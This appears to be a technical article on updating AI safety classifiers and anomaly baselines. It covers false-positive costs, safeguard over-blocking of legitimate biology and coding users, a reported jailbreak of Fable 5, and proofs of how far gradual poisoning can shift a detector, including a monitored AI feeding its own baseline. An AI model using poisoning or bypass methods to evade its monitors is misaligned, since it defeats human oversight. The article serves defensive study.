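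5. **Deployment tests.** The new version passes if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and it loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new data. In other cases it adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which takes about 8 hours. After a second failure, people take over.

The total is 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate the samples handle poorly. These totals exclude the time it takes to notice a threat and the final release review, so users may be exposed for much longer than a day.

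The classifier kept what it learned about the first new threat, with an F1 of 96.65 after the first update and 96.24 after the sixth. It also generalised to three published attacks that SESG had never trained on, with F1 scores of 92 to 97. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, which makes a high F1 easier to get. The scores correspond to catching 86% to 94% of the attacks.

The deployment tests compare each version with the one before it, so a classifier could lose up to 5 points on an old threat in every round and still pass. That didn't happen in these six rounds, but a fixed minimum score would rule it out. The tests also cover only threats that SESG has already handled. When the classifier learned about gambling, its F1 on a general moderation benchmark from OpenAI fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered to 76.8 by the sixth version. A much larger fall there would not have stopped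 the release. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit their classifiers too closely to a limited set of cases, and they recommend adding regular attacks by human testers.

The extra reinforcement learning may also have a drawback. In the round on role-play attacks, it raised the classifier's F1 on the new threat from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved F1 on all the earlier threats. But on a technique that SESG had not yet learned, F1 dropped from 73.2 to 68.7. This is only one case, but it suggests that closer training on known threats can make a classifier worse at detecting unknown ones.

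### What the classifier had to learn

Ming and colleagues examined two of the six rounds in detail, varying which new samples went into training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the classifier caught and the percentage of harmless requests it blocked.

| Training on the new threat | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked |
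|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 42.58 | 17.79 | 97.38 | 66.87 |
| All new samples | 96.92 | 2.01 | 97.62 | 1.40 |
| Hard samples only | 89.92 | 8.77 | 89.37 | 3.11 |
| Hard samples plus SESG's choice of easy ones | 98.88 | 1.50 | 97.70 | 1.71 |

On gambling, the original classifier missed more than half of the harmful requests. On role-play, it already caught 97.38% of harmful requests but also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. The update cut the share of harmless requests blocked to 1.71%. Sangfor had set out to learn a new threat quickly, but nearly all the improvement on role-play came from learning what to allow. In a test of 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless role-play requests, the new version caught about four more harmful requests and stopped blocking about 419 harmless ones.

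The size of the training set also shows this. For each label, SESG adds easy samples in proportion to the hard ones: half as many for the label that the old classifier handles better, and a quarter as many for the other. In the role-play round, it started with 1,674 hard samples and added 561 easy ones. If x of the hard samples were harmless, then

0.25x + 0.5(1,674 − x) = 561

which gives x ≈ 1,104. After the easy samples were added, about 62% of the 2,235 training samples were harmless.

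The easy samples matter because training only on hard ones can bias the classifier towards allowing or blocking requests. Most of the hard role-play samples were harmless, and training on them alone reduced the share of harmful requests caught from 97.38% to 89.37%. Most of the hard gambling samples were harmful, and training on them alone made the classifier block 8.77% of harmless requests, compared with 1.50% under SESG's method. Mixing easy and hard samples matters more than selecting them carefully, since training on all the samples worked about as well as SESG's method. The main benefit of careful selection is a smaller training set.

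Ming and colleagues drew their harmless test cases partly from traffic that the classifier had wrongly flagged. This raises the 66.87% figure, so it doesn't measure the share of all harmless role-play that Sangfor's customers had blocked. They also say the deployed classifier had let the harmful cases through, which is hard to reconcile with the original version catching 97.38% of them. The direction of the change is still clear because both versions were tested on the same cases, but the change could be much smaller in ordinary use.

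The experiment also lacks a version trained on the new harmful samples but no new harmless ones, which would most directly test fast threat learning with a frozen baseline. This version could have improved little on role-play, because the original classifier missed fewer than 3% of the harmful requests. On gambling, it might have caught most of the harmful requests, but the results with hard samples suggest that it would have blocked too many harmless ones. Other developers also seem to think that classifiers need harmless training data. Anthropic, for example, uses both harmful and harmless synthetic examples to train the real-time classifiers that guard against help with weapons of mass destruction.

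SESG learns about acceptable use fast, but it works differently from a baseline that quickly follows live traffic. Language models write the harmless training samples, and a checker compares them with a boundary that staff have drawn for that threat. An attacker can't change this boundary just by sending many borderline requests. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step because it makes the system harder to poison.

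## What does fast threat learning cost legitimate users?

Attacks are usually a tiny share of an AI system's traffic, so even an accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and block about 1,000 legitimate requests, or roughly ten for each attack it catches.

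Now a new jailbreak appears that accounts for another 10 attacks per million requests. An update catches all 10 but wrongly blocks an extra 0.01% of legitimate traffic, which is another 100 requests. An operator in a hurry could easily overlook this error, because a test on 1,000 typical harmless requests would miss it about 90% of the time.

### How small errors add up

The errors accumulate if an operator blocks quickly and unblocks slowly. For example, an operator might add 7 threat updates a month (Sangfor handled about 5), each wrongly blocking a different 0.01% of legitimate traffic. If the operator never withdraws an update, 0.84% of legitimate traffic is wrongly blocked after a year. If updates last three months on average, about 21 are in force at any time and the share levels off near 0.21%.

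The table adds these errors to the original classifier's 0.1%. It assumes that attacks stay at 1 in 10,000 and that the updates keep detection at 99%.

| Classifier | Legitimate requests blocked per million | Blocked per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 10 |
| With updates that last three months on average | 3,100 | 31 |
| After a year with no updates withdrawn | 9,400 | 95 |

In practice, some updates would block the same requests. This overlap lowers the total number of blocked requests, but it also means the same people, such as security researchers, keep getting blocked.

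This arithmetic applies to updates that only add something to block, such as a text-matching rule or a stored attack, but not to SESG, which also trains on harmless examples.

One remedy is to have each emergency block expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Old attacks can come back, so before letting a block expire, the operator should test whether the underlying classifier now catches the attack without it. If the classifier does, the block is only adding false positives.

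A block can also become less useful as the world changes. In a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, Anthropic describes a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when other tools couldn't find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

### Escalating instead of blocking

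An operator can also react to a new threat without blocking anyone immediately. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and runs on the LLM's internal activations as the LLM generates text. During the month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so about 109 in 110 escalated exchanges went through.

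This design probably accounts for little of the drop from the earlier published rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system flagged only 0.073%, and a two-stage system without the probe flagged 0.036%. The clearer gains were in efficiency and security. The new system needed 3.5% of the older one's computing power, and human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000.

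Escalation makes a hasty update much less harmful to users. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the computing cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. If a new rule escalates an extra 0.1% of traffic, f rises from about 5.5% to 5.6%. The second stage does about 2% more work, and the rule itself blocks nobody. The operator can then take longer to work out exactly what to block. In Anthropic's system, however, the probe also contributes 55% of the final score for escalated exchanges, so retraining the probe could directly cause more blocking.

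The second stage also has to detect the new attack, or it will let the escalated requests through. And if an attacker gets the first stage to classify a prompt as harmless, that prompt never reaches the second stage.

### Fast blocks and slow repairs at Anthropic

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers instead, originally Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This may not be much worse than 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many requests. If a classifier flagged each request independently with probability 0.1%, it would trigger in about 4.9% of 50-request sessions.

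Averages also obscure how much more often questions are blocked in some subjects than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, reports that nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the evaluation company Vals AI were refused. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The higher GPQA Diamond score includes answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which correctly answered most of the blocked questions.

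Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

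The update may have prevented very little harm. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, but if its tests were right, the update gave programmers more false alarms while blocking something attackers could easily get elsewhere.

Biology users waited longer for a repair. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August, about two months after launch, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. For the update, staff had to rewrite the classifier's rules in detail, consult experts, prepare new training data, retrain the classifier and check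 that it still caught harmful requests. This required much more knowledge of what legitimate biology users do than blocking the whole subject had.

Complaints continued with later models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about how saponin, a plant compound, helps remove human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, all answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. This was only one question, but it shows that a block can send a legitimate user to a model with weaker safeguards, and a malicious user could switch as easily.

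Programmers had a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have the same weights but different safeguards, so comparing them shows the safeguards' effect unusually clearly. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that Fable lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Its cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

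A published false positive rate can also leave out legitimate users whom the developer blocks on purpose. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier flags something its rules don't cover. Fable's rules cover virology and penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. So if a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question, the block doesn't count as a false positive.

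A better classifier can't tell a researcher from an attacker if both could send the same words, so the developer has to know who is asking. Anthropic took this approach in November, when it expanded the programmes through which biomedical and security organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic also hid some safeguards from users. Fable 5 originally restricted help with developing frontier LLMs without telling the user. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said hidden ones can be narrower, so they can ship quickly with few false positives. Anthropic later apologised and made the restrictions visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives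 as the company refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. Visible blocks at least let users report mistakes, which operators need to know about to correct fast updates.

### When a fast update crashed 8.5 million computers

A fast update can also cause a much larger failure than a few wrong refusals. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

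CrowdStrike already updated its software at two speeds, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It thoroughly tested the slow updates, which included machine learning models, and then released them in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. The fast updates, called Rapid Response Content, contained patterns for recognising new kinds of attack. An automatic validator checked these updates, but CrowdStrike didn't release them in stages.

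CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a slow update from February, which introduced a template with 21 fields, although the code that used it supplied only 20 values. The tests missed this because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never had to read the missing value. Several fast updates then used the template without trouble. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value in field 21. The validator approved the pattern because it also expected 21 values. Windows crashed when customers' computers tried to read the missing value.

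The original mistake was in the slow, carefully tested part, and had been there for almost five months before a fast update exposed it. A safety classifier could fail the same way if a new rule interacts badly with an older model, and testing the two separately might not reveal the problem.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. A staged release would have limited the number of crashes. CrowdStrike now sends each new pattern to a small test group, called a canary, and then to larger and larger groups. It collects data at each stage and rolls the pattern back if there is a problem. It expects this process to catch sudden increases in false alarms as well as crashes.

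A canary may be too small to reveal a slight increase in a safety classifier's over-blocking. Suppose the classifier normally flags 0.05% of requests and an update wrongly flags another 0.01%. The canary would need about 450,000 requests for the increase to reach three standard deviations of the random variation in the flag rate. Running the old and new versions on the same traffic and checking only the requests on which they disagree is more efficient. Among 100,000 requests, the new version would wrongly block about ten that the old one allowed, and staff could easily read them all.

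An operator can make rollback automatic by setting in advance how many extra requests an update may block. Restoring the old version lets the new attack through again, so the operator might keep escalating suspicious requests to a second stage in the meantime. Rollback works best for large, sudden errors, while expiry dates are more useful for small ones that never reach the limit. Hostile or mistaken reports can also corrupt threat knowledge by leading an operator to treat legitimate requests as attacks.

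### When a missed attack costs more than a refusal

Anthropic's defence of its broad biology block is that misuse could be catastrophic, while a refusal is usually just frustrating. This can be a good argument even if the classifier blocks many legitimate requests for each attack it catches. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and F the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Answering has an expected cost of pM and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so blocking is better when

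p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a miss compared with a wrong refusal | Block if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 100,000 times | 0.001% |

In the last row, the threshold is lower than the base rate of 1 attack in 10,000, so the operator should block even an average request unless there is good evidence that it's safe. Anthropic did much the same for biology when it launched Fable 5.

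The update that caught 10 attacks and blocked 100 legitimate requests would be worthwhile if a miss did more than 10 times as much harm as a refusal. For most serious threats, a miss would easily be that harmful. But if attackers move on, the update might catch only one attack in every billion requests while still blocking 100 legitimate requests per million, or 100,000 per billion. Keeping it would then be justified only if a miss were 100,000 times as harmful as a refusal. An update can therefore be clearly worthwhile in its first week but do more harm than good if kept for a year.

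Estimates of the harm from a missed threat should include only the harm that blocking would prevent. Blocking the technique in the Amazon report may have prevented almost no harm, since weaker models could do the same thing. In biology, blocking could prevent a great deal of harm, since Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases from Anthropic in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases make the concern more credible, but an operator can't use them to estimate how likely a given request is to lead to an attack.

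Besides frustrating users, a refusal can delay a medical discovery or stop a company from fixing a vulnerability. A good fallback model reduces that loss. If its answer is 80% as valuable as the original, F falls to a fifth of what it was, which justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm.

Escalating a request to a second check often leads to a smaller expected loss than answering or blocking it. Suppose refusing a harmless request causes a loss of 1, answering a harmful one causes a loss of 1,000, and running a second check that is always right causes a loss of 0.01. Escalating then has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability that the request is harmful is between 0.001% and 99%. Real checks make mistakes, so the range would be narrower, but an operator should usually escalate a merely suspicious request before blocking it.

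The case for immediate blocking is strongest when one answer could enable a catastrophe and the second stage can't yet recognise the attack. Anthropic plans to deploy preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. A broad block is easier to justify at that point because the operator doesn't yet know how to make a narrower one. Once a tested classifier can catch the same attacks while allowing more legitimate requests, the severe harm a missed attack could cause no longer justifies keeping the broad block.

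## Does a slow baseline stop gradual poisoning?

A slow baseline falls behind when legitimate use changes. The main reason to accept that lag is protection against gradual poisoning, in which an attacker shifts the baseline step by step with data the detector accepts.

Experiments can't show how much protection this gives, because a defence that survives every attack tested may fail against another. Kloft and Laskov therefore proved limits on what an attacker can achieve against their ball-shaped detector. Its radius stays fixed, and only the items it accepts move its centre. The centre starts in the right place because the operator computed it from clean data. The attacker knows the algorithm and the centre's current position, and can add data but can't change or delete anyone else's.

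Their results concern the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, measured in radii. An attack 0.2 radii outside the accepted region gets through once D reaches 0.2.

### If the attacker supplies all the data

In the worst case, every item after the clean start comes from the attacker. Suppose the operator starts with n clean items, keeps all data for ever and uses the plain average as the baseline. After i hostile items,

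D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

In 2006, Nelson and Joseph first analysed gradual poisoning of a baseline that averages all the data it has accepted. The distance an attacker can shift this baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of poisoned points, so moving it by each further radius of the accepted region takes more points than the last. But as data accumulates, the baseline also almost stops adapting to legitimate users.

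A baseline with a fixed window of n observations keeps adapting, but each hostile item can then move it by 1/n of a radius, however many came before. The worst case is

D = i/n

The table gives the number of hostile items an attacker would need for n = 1,000.

| Displacement (radii) | All data kept | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

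Keeping all the data helps a lot against attacks that look nothing like normal behaviour, but hardly at all against attacks just outside the boundary, the ones defenders have most reason to worry about.

Kloft and Laskov also studied a detector that replaces the most similar old item with each new one. In simulations, its centre still moved in proportion to the number of hostile items, although this rule might be expected to preserve variety. With high-dimensional data, the centre moved faster than under the ordinary rule. On real web traffic with a window of 250 items, each of 20 attacks succeeded with between about 5 and 90 hostile items.

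### If legitimate traffic keeps arriving

Usually an attacker supplies only part of the data, and legitimate items pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share, and suppose that legitimate items still average out at the original centre. A hostile item moves the centre forward by at most 1/n. A legitimate item moves it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger as the centre strays further. The expected displacement after the next item is therefore at most

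D + [ν − (1 − ν)D]/n

The expression in square brackets is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). Below that limit, the attacker's push is stronger than the opposing force and D grows, but the two forces balance as D approaches the limit. A baseline that starts at D = 0 never passes the limit in expectation. The window n divides the whole expression, so it changes the size of each step but not the limit.

The ceiling, in radii, is the number of hostile items per legitimate one. With 5 hostile items for every 95 legitimate ones, it is 5/95, or 0.053. The next table shows the expected displacement for that share.

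| Observations so far | Window of 1,000 | Window of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The attacker gets halfway to the ceiling after about 0.73n observations, which is 730 with the short window and 73,000 with the long one. At a thousand requests a minute, that takes 44 seconds or 73 minutes. A slow baseline delays the attacker, but only reducing the attacker's share of the observations lowers the ceiling. Keeping all the data forever doesn't lower it either, because a growing n only makes the steps smaller.

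The window does limit how far an attacker can move the centre if they can send only a fixed number of items. A thousand hostile items can move it by a whole radius when n is 1,000, but by at most 0.01 radii on average when n is 100,000. So a slow baseline protects against someone who will soon run out of money or accounts. Against someone who can supply 5% of the traffic indefinitely, it only delays the shift, which is useful if the operator acts during the delay.

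A long window also reduces how much the actual centre fluctuates around its average displacement, which is all that the ceiling limits. Kloft and Laskov bound this variance too. At a 5% share, their formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most 0.024 radii for a window of 1,000 and 0.0024 for a window of 100,000. An operator who wants a two-standard-deviation margin should therefore plan for a displacement of 0.10 radii with the short window and 0.057 with the long one.

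### How large a share would real attacks need?

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute. They used a sample of 2,950 ordinary requests and 69 examples of 20 known exploits, adjusted to resemble ordinary requests in other respects. Their detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They computed the centre from 1,000 ordinary requests and set the radius so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them.

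The exploits turned out to lie close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Rearranging the ceiling gives the smallest share that could move the centre by D:

ν = D/(1 + D)

These critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and for 15 of the 20 exploits they were above 13%.

The researchers then simulated attacks on the running-average detector for two of the exploits. For the one furthest from normal traffic, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest one, the formula gave 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. Both results matched the formula, but the simulation drew its legitimate requests repeatedly from one fixed set, so legitimate use could not drift.

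At a 16% share, the formula predicts that the poisoning will succeed after a little over three windows. With a window a hundred times longer, it would have taken a hundred times as long but still succeeded.

On a site with a million legitimate requests a day, an attacker would have to send 58,000 to 179,000 hostile ones every day. Kloft and Laskov argue that this could be prohibitive on a highly visible site. On a site with a thousand legitimate requests a day, 58 to 179 would be enough.

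These percentages don't apply to safety classifiers, because jailbreaks that pass for legitimate requests probably lie much nearer to the boundary than the web exploits did. For an attack 0.01 radii outside the boundary, the critical share is only 1%.

### Whose data does the baseline learn from?

An attacker may supply a tiny share of a company's total traffic but a large share of the data for one baseline. In a system with per-user profiles, such as NIDES, a user who plans an attack supplies all the data for their own profile. No legitimate traffic offsets the attack, so the displacement is i/n. If a NIDES profile, with its window of about 44 days, behaved like Kloft and Laskov's ball, its user could move it by 0.18 radii in about eight days and by a full radius in 44. A monitored AI that supplies most of the data for its own baseline would have the same advantage.

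The period over which an operator measures the attacker's share of traffic also matters. Suppose a service receives 100,000 legitimate requests a day, but only 2,000 between 3 and 4 a.m. Another 2,000 hostile requests in that hour would make up about 2% of the day's traffic but half of the hour's. A baseline with a window of 500 could move by about one radius within the hour, while one with a window of 100,000 could move by at most 0.02 radii on average. An operator with a short window must therefore limit the attacker's share hour by hour, while one with a long window can rely more on the daily average.

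The operator can't observe ν directly, because the hostile items that matter are the ones the detector accepts as normal. The number of attacks it blocks is therefore a poor guide to how many it has learned from.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) also holds only if the detector accepts every legitimate item. As the centre moves, some legitimate items on the far side fall outside the accepted region and stop pulling it back. If a detector with a 5% hostile share rejected half of all legitimate items, hostile ones would make up 9.5% of the items it learned from. If it rejected nine in ten, they would make up 34%. If it rejected all of them, it would learn only from the attacker, and the displacement would again grow without limit.

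Kloft and Laskov's remedy uses those rejections as a warning. Let α be the highest acceptable false alarm rate, meaning the fraction of legitimate items that the detector rejects. If the rate goes above α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. Under this rule, the expected displacement is never more than

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

This is the earlier ceiling with ν replaced by ν + α − να. When ν and α are both small, accepting a false alarm rate of α is about as bad as giving the attacker an extra share of α. The table shows the effect when the attacker's share is 5%.

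| Limit on false alarms (α) | Ceiling on displacement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.053 |
| 0.5% | 0.058 |
| 5% | 0.108 |
| 20% | 0.316 |

The alarm stops the runaway that would otherwise begin once the detector rejected too many legitimate items, but it doesn't lower the ceiling below ν/(1 − ν).

In their web test, Kloft and Laskov judged 0.5%, five times the detector's normal false alarm rate, to be a reasonable limit. At that limit, the largest share that the bound rules out for the nearest exploit falls only slightly, from 5.5% to 5.0%. A much lower limit would have kept updates switched off almost permanently, and a much higher one could have let an attack go unnoticed.

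They measured false alarms on 500 set-aside legitimate requests, so each wrong flag counted for 0.2%, and three were enough to exceed the limit. In live use, the operator would need people to check flagged items, because a rise in flags could also mean the detector was catching more attacks. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until the operator has a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate.

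### When legitimate behaviour moves

The proofs assume that legitimate data stay centred on the original baseline. If their average moves by m radii towards an attack, the ceiling measured from the original centre becomes

m + ν/(1 − ν)

A drift of 0.1 radii towards the furthest web exploit would leave the attacker only 0.079 radii to cover and lower the critical share from 15.2% to 7.3%. Drift away from the exploit would make the attack harder. Refusing to follow the drift doesn't solve the problem, because a baseline that lags behind rejects legitimate items, so hostile items make up a larger share of what it learns from. A longer window increases the lag.

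Drift in normal behaviour can make detectors perform worse. In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that learn normal activity from cloud logs. The dataset has 27,000 normal traces and 2,500 attack traces, covering changes of application, software version and cloud architecture. These changes reduced the detectors' F1 scores by 17% on average and by up to 34%. The figures don't show how far normal behaviour moved. But a new software version can change normal behaviour within a day, whereas Kloft and Laskov's model assumes that the average never changes.

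Retraining on some of the new logs raised F1 by up to 27%. Yu and colleagues warn that new logs usually have no labels and may contain attacks, so someone has to label them before the detector learns from them.

Drift also sets off the false-alarm stop when there is no attack. *METANOIA* (2025) describes high false positives caused by drift as a general problem for long-running intrusion detectors. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 combinations of models and datasets. Detectors set to flag 10% of ordinary items flagged 19.4% of new ones. These detectors never updated, so poisoning couldn't have caused the increase. The tests used images, text and documents from research datasets, and live security traffic may drift more or less.

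In these tests, the new data differed mainly in how widely they were spread, and moving the centre didn't improve the results. Kloft and Laskov's detector moves its centre but keeps its radius fixed, so even perfect updates wouldn't have corrected the false alarms. Letting the radius adapt might help, but Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker could then poison the radius too.

If drift triggers the stop, restoring an earlier baseline can make matters worse. The old baseline fits current use even less well, so the alarm is likely to go off again. The operator could raise the limit instead, but that weakens the guarantee. With a limit of 20% and an attacker's share of 5%, the ceiling is 0.316 radii, six times what it would be without false alarms. At that level the bound no longer rules out any of the 20 web exploits.

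A detector that learns from its own decisions can even poison itself. Balachandran tested one that keeps a store of unusual items and adds the most unusual part of every batch. When genuine outliers were rare and came in bursts, many batches contained none, so the detector stored ordinary items instead. These eventually made up more than 90% of the store, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.163. For a similar detector that stored typical items, it fell by only 0.026. An unusual item isn't necessarily a threat, but the comparison suggests that collecting threats automatically from unlabelled traffic can be riskier than learning a baseline from it. This is another reason to have people confirm new threats, as Sangfor does.

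### Drift and poisoning can look the same

Better statistics can't fully solve the problem, because legitimate drift and poisoning can produce identical traffic. Balachandran proves this by comparing two situations. In one, legitimate users have started to send more of the requests that used to be unusual for them. In the other, their behaviour hasn't changed, but an attacker is sending requests that look exactly like those unusual ones. A detector without labels receives the same data in both cases, so it has to treat them alike.

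This puts a limit on how many attacks it can catch. Suppose the detector has to keep its false positive rate at or below α in the first situation, and hostile items make up a fraction π of the traffic in the second. It can then catch at most

α / [π + α(1 − π)]

of the hostile items. With α = 10% and π = 5%, that is 69%. Security systems usually need far fewer false positives, and with α = 0.1% the limit falls to 2%. This is a worst case in which the hostile items exactly match the most unusual legitimate ones. Attacks that differ in some visible way are easier to catch. Still, an operator can't tell from unlabelled traffic alone which case applies, so it needs labels or some other trusted information.

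Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion about models that learn a series of tasks. They study weight penalties similar to elastic weight consolidation. If an attacker can shift the data even slightly in a constant fraction of tasks, no such penalty can guarantee in general that the model's excess error will shrink to zero. They attribute this to the difficulty of telling a hostile shift from a legitimate change in the task. They do prove guarantees for attacks that affect only a few tasks, and for frequent attacks that add limited noise without shifting the average. Neither guarantee covers gradual poisoning, which repeatedly shifts the average.

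This is consistent with Kloft and Laskov. With a 5% share, their attacker can hold the centre 0.053 radii from its proper place for as long as the attack lasts. That error is limited, and it may be acceptable if every serious attack lies much further than that from the boundary.

### Beyond a ball and a moving average

Kloft and Laskov's ceiling applies to a detector far simpler than a neural network. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general way to calculate such guarantees. It assumes that each item has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who sees everything the learner has done so far and adapts to it. In principle, the method gives an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average success against any rule that updates a model one item at a time, but Bose and colleagues could calculate it only for running averages and linear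 two-class classifiers.

Some neural detectors have proved harder to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that a detector for industrial control systems withstood the paper's poisoning methods for all ten relevant attacks in a standard dataset. A better poisoning method might still succeed. Physical laws also limit what a water plant's sensors can plausibly report, whereas people's requests to an AI system have no comparable constraint.

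## How can a baseline be updated safely?

Even if an operator can't calculate how far an attacker could move a baseline, they can still limit its movement directly. Legitimate drift and poisoning may produce identical traffic, so the limit has to be measured against an anchor, which is a fixed reference that traffic can't change, such as a trusted copy of the baseline or a set of cases that people have labelled.

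### Two moving baselines and a fixed anchor

Comparing a fast baseline with a slow one is easier because it needs no trusted data. A sudden change moves the fast baseline first, and the gap between the two triggers an alarm. NIDES similarly compared a user's latest records with a longer history.

This check can miss steady movement. If the accepted traffic moves by s per observation, a baseline with η = 0.2 lags the traffic by about 5s and one with η = 0.01 by about 100s, so the gap between the baselines never exceeds about 95s. The table shows the distances in radii for s = 0.001.

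| Observations | Movement of fast baseline | Movement of slow baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 9.90 | 0.10 |

An alarm set at a gap of 0.2 would never sound, although both baselines end up about ten radii from where they started.

A limit on the size of each update has the same weakness. Suppose an operator updates the baseline every week and rejects any change of more than 0.02 radii. An attacker wants the classifier to accept an attack that lies 0.1 radii outside the boundary, and moves the baseline towards it by 0.01 radii a week. Every update is within the limit, and the baseline moves the full 0.1 radii in ten weeks. The operator could also set a limit of 0.05 radii on the total distance from an anchor, which is a copy of the baseline from week 0. This would stop the attacker's progress after five weeks,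 halfway to the attack.

| Week | Change this week | Distance from anchor | Weekly limit (0.02) | Total limit (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Passes | Passes |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Passes | Fails |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Passes | Fails |

With only the weekly limit, the attack succeeds in week 10, but the total limit stops the updates in week 6. If the operator enforces the total limit every time, no attack more than 0.05 radii outside the original boundary can get in. This holds whatever the attacker's share of the traffic, whereas the ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) that Kloft and Laskov proved is useful only if the operator can estimate that share.

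Legitimate drift also counts toward the limit. If legitimate use moves by 0.005 radii a week, the baseline reaches the limit after ten weeks, even without an attacker. The operator then has to accept more false positives or approve a new anchor. Routinely approving new anchors would defeat the purpose of the limit, because two moves of 0.05 radii are enough for the attack to succeed. Keeping the original anchor as well and checking each new one against it is safer.

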